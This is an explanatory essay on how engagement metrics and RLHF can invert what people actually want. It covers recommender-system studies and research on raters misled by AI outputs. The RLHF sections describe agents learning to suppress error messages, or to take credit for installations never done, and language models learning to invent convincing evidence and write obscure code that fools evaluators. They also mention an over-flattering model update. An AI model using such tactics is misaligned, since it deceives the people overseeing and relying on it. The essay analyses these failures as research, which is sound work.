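A company that treats this score as a measure of what people want assumes that people engage more with things that are better for them. That assumption is its model of human behaviour, and it can be wrong even if every prediction of engagement is right. For example, a company may correctly predict who will reply to an infuriating post, but if people reply to posts they would rather not have seen, a positive weight on replies has the wrong sign.

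### Potato chips and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host. A guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host, who only wants the guest to be happy, refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. The paper's model likewise assumes that the platform's only goal is its users' welfare, so any harm comes from misreading behaviour rather than pursuing profit.

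In the model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of each user. While the reflective self is interested, it gets an average value v from each item, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Each item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. The impulsive self wants one more item with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. When it does, the person moves on to the next item without thinking.

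A visit therefore has two phases. In the first, the reflective self enjoys 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. In the second, it has had enough but can't leave until the impulsive self loses interest. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the phases together gives

use = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p)

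Greater moreishness increases use and reduces benefit. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and doesn't if the expected benefit is negative. The table shows the results for v = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.75 | 4 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.67 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
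| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0 (the person quits) | 0 |

Two of these changes double the length of a visit from 2 items to 4, but one doubles the benefit and the other halves it. A company that measures only the length of visits can't tell them apart. If it concludes that users like whatever lengthens their visits, it puts a positive weight on moreishness when the true weight is negative. As it makes the content more moreish, use climbs steadily until people suddenly quit. Use peaks just before they quit, when the benefit has already fallen to zero.

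Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad for people. Suppose the average value of an item is 3 + p instead of 3, so that it rises with moreishness, and q stays at 0.5. Use and benefit then rise together until p is about 0.29, where the benefit peaks at 4.17. Beyond that, use keeps rising while the benefit falls, so higher use indicates lower benefit. At p = 0.85, the person consumes 7.7 items for no benefit.

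Usage can mislead even when people don't act on impulse. Suppose someone needs to fix a tap. A short tutorial takes 2 clips worth 5 each, while a padded one takes 5 clips worth 2 each. After subtracting W = 1 for each clip, the short tutorial gives a benefit of 8 and the padded one gives 5, but the padded one gets more use. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it is either more moreish than the best content or holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item.

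Engagement is therefore a good guide when nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Kleinberg and colleagues call such content salad. For example, suppose p never exceeds 0.1, every average value is within 0.1 of 3, and people would consume 4 items per visit if shown the content that is best for them. Choosing the most engaging content instead would reduce their benefit by at most 1.14, from about 8.

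The model is simplified and has not been fitted to data here. Both the model and the working standard of what a person would choose after reflection assume that the reflective self's preferences are what the person wants. The model shows that a reversal is possible, but not how often one occurs.

### Tweets that people engage with but don't want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for such a reversal on Twitter, now called X. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking had chosen for each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

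Participants rated the tweets chosen by the ranking slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they rated the ranking's choices lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a random tweet chosen by the ranking would beat a random recent one about 52% of the time overall, but only about 45% of the time if both were political. (The only possible answers were yes, no and indifferent, so these percentages are rough.)

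Overall, the link is weak but in the right direction. It is much weaker than users' behaviour suggests, since Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that users whom Twitter kept on a chronological timeline saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. The political result is a reversal, but only in the average comparison between two selections of tweets. It doesn't show that people wanted less politics, or that the ranking got every user's political preferences backwards.

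Anger may explain the difference, because it can make people reply to a tweet without making them want another one like it. The political tweets that the ranking chose sounded angrier than the recent ones, by 0.75 standard deviations, and readers felt angrier too, by 0.37. Across all topics, the tweets it chose also expressed more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations.

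The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and each survey covered only the top of the timeline at one moment. The ranking also influenced which recent tweets people saw, because people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them.

For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The interviewees put most of the blame on rankings that favor engagement over quality. The researchers excluded people without this gap between stated preferences and behavior, so the interviews can help explain the gap but can't show how common it is.

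### The angry reaction

Facebook added five reactions alongside the "like": love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017, its ranking counted each one as five likes, according to internal documents described in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). The company reasoned that posts with many reactions kept people engaged.

Suppose one post gets 100 likes and another gets 40 likes and 15 angry reactions. If an angry reaction counts five times as much as a like, the second post scores 40 + 75 = 115 and ranks first. With a weight of 1.5 it scores 62.5, and with a weight of zero it scores 40.

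Some people who clicked "angry" were objecting to the post. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had encouraged users to click the angry face on posts they disliked, and that users didn't know this would bring them more of the same. They were like the user who has the buttons backwards and presses left to go right. But a person may also be angry about the event a post describes and glad to have heard of it, so giving the click a negative weight would have been wrong for some users too.

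Facebook took years to remove the extra weight it gave angry reactions. According to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, the company cut the weight of an angry reaction to four likes in 2018. By 2019 its data scientists had found that posts with angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxic language and low-quality news. Facebook cut the weight of the reactions to 1.5 likes in 2020, and eventually cut the angry reaction's weight to zero. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that users then got less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a short blog post about the documents, adds that the change had no effect on engagement.

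These results are good evidence that the weight was promoting bad posts, but only indirect evidence about what users wanted, because the data scientists measured content, not preferences. The effect on the whole feed is also easy to exaggerate. The Cato Institute points out that "love" had the same weight, and people used it 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". Love therefore added far more to scores in total, and the angry reaction would have mattered mostly for the minority of posts that attracted a lot of it.

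Facebook also weighted reshared posts heavily. Its own researchers concluded that this made angry voices louder, according to internal memos obtained by The Wall Street Journal (2021). Some European political parties told the company that they had shifted their policy positions to do better under the ranking. A wrong weight can therefore change what people publish as well as which posts come first, leaving fewer posts that users want to see.

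### People who hide what they like

People who know that a system learns from their behaviour may deliberately behave differently. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who would enjoy a cat video but may skip it because they expect that watching it will fill their feed with cat videos.

Suppose a user is shown a cat video that is worth 1 to her. If she watches it, she expects her next ten videos to be about cats, and by then each will be worth only 0.2. If she scrolls past, she expects ten mixed videos worth an average of 0.5 each. Watching gives her 1 + 2 = 3 and scrolling past gives her 5, so she scrolls past. An observer who assumes her choice depends only on the current video infers she would rather see no video than a cat video.

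This does her no harm as long as the ranking works as she thinks, since she gets the mixture she wanted. It causes trouble when somebody uses the record for another purpose. For example, a new system trained on it would learn to show her no cat videos, even if it could have shown her one a day.

Cen and colleagues tested whether people behave like this by building a music player and recruiting 750 people, 657 of whom remained in the analysis. Everyone heard randomly chosen songs. Before the second of two five-minute sessions, the researchers told some participants that the system would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average and the second 6.4, although the songs and the player did not differ between the groups.

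The researchers had also told half of the participants at the start that they would get personal recommendations at the end. These participants gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. They apparently gave up some listening to teach the system their tastes.

The experiment shows that the same tastes can produce very different behaviour depending on what people believe about the system. It doesn't show that the behaviour misrepresented those tastes, and the extra likes and dislikes may well have made them clearer. The evidence for reversals comes from the survey afterwards, in which nearly half of the participants said they adapted their behaviour on real platforms. Some of them said they ignored things they liked to avoid getting too much of them.

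### Using a platform and wishing it gone

An observer can also infer the opposite of what people want when people neither act on impulse nor hide anything. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studied products that people use because others do, though they would prefer that the product didn't exist. American college students were asked to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. They had a reason to answer honestly, because some would later get a real offer based on their answers. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) gives the average answers of students who used each platform.

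| Who deactivates their account for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Needs to receive $55 | Needs to receive $47 |
| The student, while the researchers also ask other participants to | Needs to receive $39 | Needs to receive $37 |
| All participants at the university, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

An observer who sees a student open TikTok every day, or turn down $50 to give it up, correctly infers that the student prefers using it to being the only one without it. The observer would be wrong to conclude that the student is better off because TikTok exists. Being on TikTok with everyone else is worth $55 more than being left out, but $24 less than a campus without it. Being left out is therefore $79 worse than a campus without TikTok, and the corresponding gap for Instagram is $53.

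This is another error about the choice set. Students choose whether to use the platform while others are using it, but they can't choose a campus without it. A company could run thousands of experiments in which single users lose access, and every one would suggest that the platform makes people better off.

The students' explanations fit this account. Among users who wished they and their friends could all deactivate, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without Maps, an app the researchers included for comparison because it has no social side.

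The share of students caught in the trap depends on how they are asked. In the paid choices, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform, but only 33% said directly that they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. The average value that Instagram users put on the platform was negative, even though slightly fewer than half of them would pay for it to disappear. College students depend on shared social life more than most people, so the amounts may be smaller in other groups.

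### How good a guide is engagement overall?

Most engagement probably reflects some kind of value. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms have kept groups of users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and that these users spent less time on the platforms and were less likely to keep coming back. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to come back, so coming back is better evidence of benefit than the length of a visit. It is still poor evidence in a collective trap, where people come back because everyone else does.

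A chronological feed isn't a neutral standard either. When Facebook gave one to some users in 2020, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by 70%, because Facebook's normal ranking also used measures of quality.

A change to a recommendation system can raise engagement at first and lower it later, or the reverse. Facebook removed some of its quality measures for a random group of users, and the biggest effect was that they saw more clickbait. After a month they were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted videos it classified as trashy, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. A company that judged either change by a two-week test would have been wrong about its long-term effect on engagement.

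A less divisive feed does not always reduce engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a browser extension to test several alternative rankings. Taken together, they reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X.

Asking people what they want has its own problems. Cunningham and colleagues note that people answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world. On a five-point scale, most answers are a 4 or a 5. Few people answer at all, so platforms have to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, which means the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation. Companies can also try different wordings until they find one that supports a decision they have already made.

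Even honest ratings may not match what someone would want on reflection. Milli and colleagues built a timeline for each participant from the ten tweets that person had rated highest. These timelines were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because they left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's timelines.

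Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys more modestly, to find out where engagement reliably shows what users want. A company could ask people how they felt about visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too hard to stop consuming. This takes far fewer answers than ranking every post by survey.

### What platforms now add to engagement

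Companies have begun to use survey answers in the ranking itself. Meta asks randomly chosen users of Facebook Reels, a feed of short videos, how well a video matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI model based on user feedback* (2026) describes a small model that learns to predict the answers, largely from the engagement predictions the main system already makes. Videos with a high predicted answer move up the feed and those with a low one move down. In effect, the survey answers help determine how the system interprets each kind of engagement.

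Meta's earlier rules of thumb for guessing people's interests blurred those interests without reversing them. When the rules identified a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. But the rules judged 59.5% of all videos correctly and found 45.4% of the real matches, which together imply that only about 39% of videos were real matches. The rules therefore did better than picking videos at random. Meta's new model raised the 48.3% to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and engagement rose by 5.2%.

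Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) reports that Facebook has also given viewers of Reels a "Not Interested" button. Pressing it shows much more clearly than an angry-face reaction that a user wants less of something. However, most platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that only a few per cent of users touch controls of this kind.

The choice of survey question determines which preference the ranking serves. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared three questions: whether a video matched people's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to come back for more like it. Only the last significantly improved predictions of who would return the next day, raising accuracy from 78% to 83%. In a 14-day test, a ranking that used predicted answers to that question slightly increased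 visits and reduced "not interested" responses by 2.6%.

That result makes the question attractive to a company that wants people to return, but people can return without benefiting. The two questions that did worse may still be better measures of whether the video was good for the viewer. None of the three would reveal a collective trap, because a student who would pay for Instagram to disappear from campus could truthfully answer that a video matched her interests, was worth her time and would bring her back tomorrow.

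## When does RLHF misread a single rater?

RLHF avoids some of the problems of inferring preferences from clicks, since a rater at work isn't scrolling on impulse or hiding their tastes. But developers who use the Bradley-Terry model still assume, in practice, that the rater sees everything relevant, judges each output by its results, and makes only random mistakes.

Each of these assumptions can fail with just one rater, before any disagreement between raters comes into it.

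### When the rater sees only part

In 2017, researchers used ratings of videos to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it was holding the ball and approved (Lang and Forré, 2025, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*).

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what RLHF learns from a rater who sees only part of what happened. In their model, the rater forms a belief about what happened from whatever is visible, then chooses between two outputs according to their expected reward under that belief. The developer's model leaves out this belief, so training treats the reward the rater expects as the actual reward. With unlimited comparisons, and if the same events always look the same to the rater, training favours the policy that looks best to the rater.

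In the main example, an AI agent has installed graphics card drivers, which are worth 1 to the rater. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the drivers. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure subtracts a further 1. The rater sees only a log.

If only the drivers appear in the log, the agent may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or it may have failed to install CUDA and hidden the error, for a total of −5. A rater who thinks these equally likely values the log at −2. A log with a visible failure is worth −4. With β = 1, the rater therefore prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 88% of the time. A rater who knew the facts would prefer it only 27% of the time.

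The table gives the average value of each policy if the installation succeeds half the time.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value | Value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, which reverses the correct order of a pair of policies. The sign of the weight on hiding a failure is also reversed: it should be −1, but the inferred weight is +2. The full ranking is not reversed, because stopping comes last in both columns.

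Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. Compared with the best policy, the agent leads the rater to overestimate its work by more, which makes that work look better. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive.

A more suspicious rater would prevent it here only if they put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6, or about 83%. In general the threshold is 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty the rater gives for hiding a failure. A rater who penalizes hiding more needs less suspicion, and at r = 5 the threshold is 50%.

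Suspicion can cause a different failure. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers. A rater who is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure values stopping at −4.4, although its true value is 1. The same rater correctly values trying CUDA and logging the errors at −2.5. RLHF therefore selects an installation that will probably fail, just to show that the agent is hiding nothing. This is overjustification, in which the agent reduces the rater's underestimate of its work but does the work worse. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the weekly meeting defending last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next.

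In a second example, the rater's trust in a silent log determines which failure occurs. The agent has installed the programming language Python, worth 1, and can add NumPy, a package for numerical work. Success adds 5 and failure subtracts 1, and the two are equally likely. A successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can make it produce a long log, which subtracts 1 because the rater has to read it. The best policy is to install NumPy quietly. A rater who is 90% sure that silence means success values a silent log at 5.5, so the agent learns to stop after Python and get credit for NumPy without installing it. If the rater is only 10% sure, the agent learns to produce the long log.

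Both cases are also reversals, since the rater's feedback ranks a worse policy above the best one, but the trusting rater loses 2 and the distrustful one only 0.5. Lang and colleagues prove that if what the rater sees depends only on what happened, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is would disappear on average if the rater knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, but they consider that unrealistic.

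#### Correcting for what the rater believes

A developer who knew the rater's beliefs could sometimes undo the error. In the NumPy example, the developer can infer from the other logs that stopping after Python is worth 1. If the rater is 90% sure that a silent log means success and values that log at 5.5, the developer can solve 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (value of a silent success) = 5.5 to find that a silent success is worth 6.

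The same method fails for CUDA. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely and values that log at 11. The feedback then shows only that the two kinds of success are worth 11 on average. In truth both are worth 11, but the feedback would be the same if a success were worth 1 without suppression and 21 with it. If the installation succeeds half the time, suppressing errors would then be worth 8 on average and logging them −1.5.

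Comparing more logs would not distinguish the two sets of values, because both predict the same choices. In general, ambiguity remains whenever the reward function can change without changing the expected reward, under the rater's beliefs, of anything the rater might see (apart from adding the same amount to everything). The developer then needs another source of information, such as a few expensive checks in which the rater sees everything.

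Lang and colleagues tested four versions of these examples with a simulated rater. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while training that used the rater's true beliefs found it in three of the four versions. They attribute one of those successes to luck because ambiguity remained. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

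Lang and Forré model a rater's beliefs about features, such as whether a program works or has a security flaw, because real raters don't work out the probability of every possible sequence of events. The rater's score is a weighted sum of the features the rater believes are present.

Suppose the rater values working code at 2 and a security flaw at −3. The rater misses the flaw in one working program and gives it a 2. If the developer knows that the rater noticed no flaw in any program, the scores don't reveal the weight on flaws, and +3 fits them as well as −3. If the rater then notices a flaw in another working program and scores it −1, the developer can infer that the weight is −1 − 2 = −3 and correct the first program's score to −1.

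Ordinary training assumes that the rater saw both flaws, so it would average the two scores to 0.5. A safe program scores 2, so flaws would get a weight of −1.5, which is blurred but not reversed. If the rater missed every flaw and flaws were unrelated to anything else the rater noticed, the weight would be zero. Even a zero weight can reverse a choice between programs, because if the rater likes simple code and security checks make code longer, training will favour the simpler, unsafe program.

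The correction depends on knowing what the rater noticed, which is hard to find out. Lang and Forré suggest estimating it from the internal features of a large AI model, assuming that a simple linear translation could turn those features into the ones people use. Their paper is theoretical, and they don't test this.

### When the rater is persuaded

A rater can have all the evidence but not enough time to check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether ordinary RLHF teaches a model to exploit that lack of time.

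In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

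The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. For the reading task, they tried one reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general chatbot preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

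| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Raters' approval rose in all three cases, but the models' answers were hardly more correct. After RLHF, the reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the raters had to rely more on their own tests. One incorrect program passed all the tests its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set and was easier to recognise as wrong.

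Raters spent the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and slightly longer on programs written after it, so they weren't simply being lazier. The error rate also rose for most individual raters, from 71% to 90% of them across the three cases. When the researchers rewarded correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often, so the faulty reward was probably to blame.

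Whether this is a sign reversal depends on which inference we look at. RLHF didn't make the models' answers less correct overall, so there is no evidence that the learned reward favoured wrong answers. It favoured persuasiveness, and training optimised for that instead of accuracy.

The raters' verdicts afterwards are more worrying. In the first row of the table, 58.5% of them were wrong, which is worse than tossing a coin. If about half the model's answers were right, the raters approved roughly 65% of the wrong answers and only 48% of the right ones. Wen and colleagues used these verdicts only to measure the effect, but a developer who trained a new reward model on them would reverse the preference for correct answers. On the same assumption, the raters in the second row approved about 74% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, so that preference would be heavily blurred but not reversed.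 (These are rough estimates, because the approval rates for wrong answers come only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after.)

These rates come from models with about 7 billion parameters, much weaker than the leading models of 2026, so they don't show how often a current model would mislead its raters. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes on questions like these, but its arguments for the remaining ones may be more convincing. Longer time limits or more expert raters could also change the result.

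Flattery can win a rater's approval, just as a convincing argument can. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

### When the rater judges decisions

In RLHF for robots and game-playing agents, raters usually compare short clips of behaviour. Developers assume that each step has a reward and that raters tend to prefer the clip with the higher total. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people pay more attention to whether the agent is making good decisions than to that total.

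Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and each step costs 1. In one clip it drives two steps closer, and in another it drives two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the usual model predicts that raters will be indifferent. Most people would prefer the first clip. Knox and colleagues account for this with regret, which measures how much worse the agent did than it could have:

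regret = best total from the start − (reward during the clip + best total from the end)

The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4.

Both models were tested on 1,812 comparisons by 50 people who had learned the rules of a delivery game. On comparisons the models hadn't been fitted to, the summed-reward model typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The regret model was better but still left most of the variation unexplained.

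#### To finish or to keep going

The summed-reward model has a weakness that can reverse an inferred preference. Adding a constant to the reward for every step changes the totals of any two equal-length clips by the same amount, so it doesn't change which clip the model predicts people will prefer. This is harmless if every task lasts equally long, but not if the agent can end the task early.

Suppose the van is one step from its destination, and the task ends when it arrives or after ten steps. If each step is worth −1, arriving at once totals −1 and driving around totals −10, so the van should arrive. If each step is worth +1, the totals are 1 and 10, so the van should avoid its destination. Under this model, comparisons of equal-length clips can't distinguish these two rewards, and training may produce either. If it produces +1 when −1 is correct, every policy's total has the wrong sign,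 which reverses the ranking of all policies.

This can happen even if raters judge clips by total reward. If they judge by regret, their choices contain more information, but a developer who assumes summed reward can still misuse it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that the learned function then approximates how far each action falls short of the best one available. For the van, a step closer scores 0 and a step away scores −2, because the van wastes that step and another to come back.

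If the best action in every situation scores exactly 0, using these scores as rewards preserves the best policies. But the comparisons don't determine the zero point. The table shows what happens if training adds a constant to every score.

| Learned reward | Nothing added | 0.5 added | 1.5 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step closer | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| One step away | −2 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| One step away and back | −2 | −1 | 1 |

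In all three columns, a step closer ranks above a step away, and the predicted choices between clips of equal length are the same. But with 1.5 added, the van gains a reward of 1 every time it backs away and returns. If there is no time limit, it can earn more by doing this forever than by arriving. This reverses the preference between finishing and not finishing, although the learned reward still ranks each pair of steps correctly.

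The simplest solution is to take the highest-scoring action in each situation without adding up future scores. The van then drives to its destination in all three cases. Another common precaution is to make every task the same length. In the 2022 experiments, the summed-reward model did very badly on tasks that could end early until the researchers corrected for the arbitrary constant. In the main experiment with human comparisons, both models led to nearly optimal driving when there was enough data. The summed-reward model's remaining disadvantage was that it did so less often than the regret model with small datasets.

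#### When a good outcome looks bad

When a rater judges decisions rather than outcomes, RLHF can also infer that the better of two outcomes is the worse one. Suppose an agent can decline a bet and get 0, or accept it and have an even chance of winning 9 or losing 10. The bet loses 0.5 on average, so accepting it has a regret of 0.5 whether the agent wins or loses. About 62% of the time, the rater prefers a clip of the agent declining to a clip of it winning.

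A developer who assumes the rater is judging outcomes infers that winning 9 is worth −0.5. The agent still correctly declines this bet, but it would also refuse the 9 if somebody later offered it with no risk.

#### Chatbots and the wording of the question

These problems matter less when a rater judges a single complete answer from a chatbot. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that most RLHF for language models treats each answer as one decision, which largely removes the difference between summed reward and regret. For longer conversations, developers have often trained the model to make each answer score well without considering later ones. This would be short-sighted if the scores were ordinary rewards, but Knox and colleagues point out that it makes sense if raters judge decisions, because a score for a decision already accounts for its consequences.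 An agent that adds up learned rewards over many steps is still exposed to these problems.

The 2025 paper also tests changing the raters to fit the model. The researchers trained people to judge clips by summed reward or by regret, and in another experiment they changed the wording of the question. Rewording brought people's choices closer to the intended model, but the effect was significant only for some models in some settings. Rewording would not help a rater who can't tell which decision is better.

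### When praise is a lesson

Some systems learn from praise and criticism of each action instead of comparisons. A person who praises a learner may only mean that the last action was right. Treating the praise as a reward to collect still seems natural, because the tendency to repeat what is rewarded is so basic to psychology. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) compares that tendency to gravity in physics.

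Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, had people train virtual animals to test whether their feedback worked as reward or as communication. The feedback fitted communication better. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) reach the same conclusion in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*.

Suppose a trainer wants a virtual dog to walk to a door three steps away. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the door and −0.5 for each step away from it. If the dog treats these numbers as rewards, walking straight to the door earns 3. Stepping back and then forward earns 0.5, and the dog can repeat this indefinitely. After seven repetitions it has earned 3.5 and is still three steps from the door, so a dog that maximises its total reward does not need to reach the door.

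This reverses the inferred preference between reaching the door and staying away from it, even though the trainer praised only correct steps and criticised only wrong ones. The cause is the same as for the van that backs away and returns. If the trainer criticised wrong steps at least as strongly as they praised right ones, the detours would earn nothing overall. But a trainer who meant the praise as information has no reason to balance it this way, and one who wants to be encouraging may well praise more strongly than they criticise.

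A learner that treats the feedback as information avoids the problem. It takes +1 to mean "right move" and −0.5 to mean "wrong move", so it walks to the door whatever the exact numbers are. But the same reading would be a mistake if the trainer meant the numbers as rewards to collect. If someone pays a child for each plate washed, for example, the child is supposed to earn more by washing more plates.

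## Can pooling many raters produce a ranking they reject?

Chatbot developers usually collect judgements from many raters and fit one reward model to all of them. This assumes that the raters share one reward function and that any disagreement is noise. If raters want different things, the model can rank options the wrong way round even when each rater sees everything and reports their own preferences perfectly.

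*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't in the reward model's input. The rater's identity is a common example. The paper describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students.

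Suppose 80% of the users are too well off to qualify, and each loses 0.1 by reading about the grant. The other 20% gain 5 each. On average the information is worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92. But 80% of the judgements favour leaving it out, so the Bradley-Terry model gives it a value of −1.39, and the chatbot learns to omit it.

### Reversed for whom?

When raters disagree about two options, any single ranking gets the pair backwards for some of them, so a reversal counts as a mistake only by some further standard. In the Pell Grant example, that standard is average welfare. Using it is a normative assumption because it requires comparing how much different people care.

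A pooled ranking can usually avoid contradicting what most raters prefer between any two options. The exception is a cycle, in which most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Contradicting the majority may be desirable if the minority has much more at stake. But if every rater prefers A to B, neither majority rule nor average welfare can justify ranking B above A.

### How the favourite can lose

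Suppose the canteen asks 100 diners to compare its dishes two at a time. Sixty of them like curry best, then soup, then salad. The other 40 like soup best, then salad, then curry. The table shows how often each dish wins.

| Dish | Against curry | Against soup | Against salad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Soup | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Salad | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

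Curry is the favourite of 60 diners and beats both other dishes. But if the canteen asks about every pair equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks soup first, with scores of 0.31 for soup, 0 for curry and −1.24 for salad.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this fit always ranks options by their average win rate (the last column of the table), a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. At the best fit, each option's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. An option with a higher fitted reward has a higher predicted chance of beating each opponent, so its total is higher too. Soup gets its high total by beating salad every time, which doesn't show whether diners prefer it to curry.

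The result also depends on how often the canteen asks about each pair, even if diners' tastes stay the same. If diners compare curry with soup twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs, the two dishes tie. If they compare them four times as often, curry leads by 0.19.

Whether soup is the wrong answer depends on how strongly the diners feel. The table below gives two sets of values that would produce the same choices.

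| | Curry | Soup | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 60, strong feelings about curry | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The 60, mild feelings about curry | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| The 40, in both cases | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average if the 60 feel strongly | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Average if the 60 feel mildly | 0.72 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

If the 60 feel strongly, curry is best both for the majority and on average, so the fit's ranking is wrong by both standards. If they feel mildly, soup is better on average and the fit is right to rank it first. No method could use these comparisons to distinguish the two cases, however many the canteen collected. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result that, with hidden context, comparisons alone can't always reveal which option has the higher average value.

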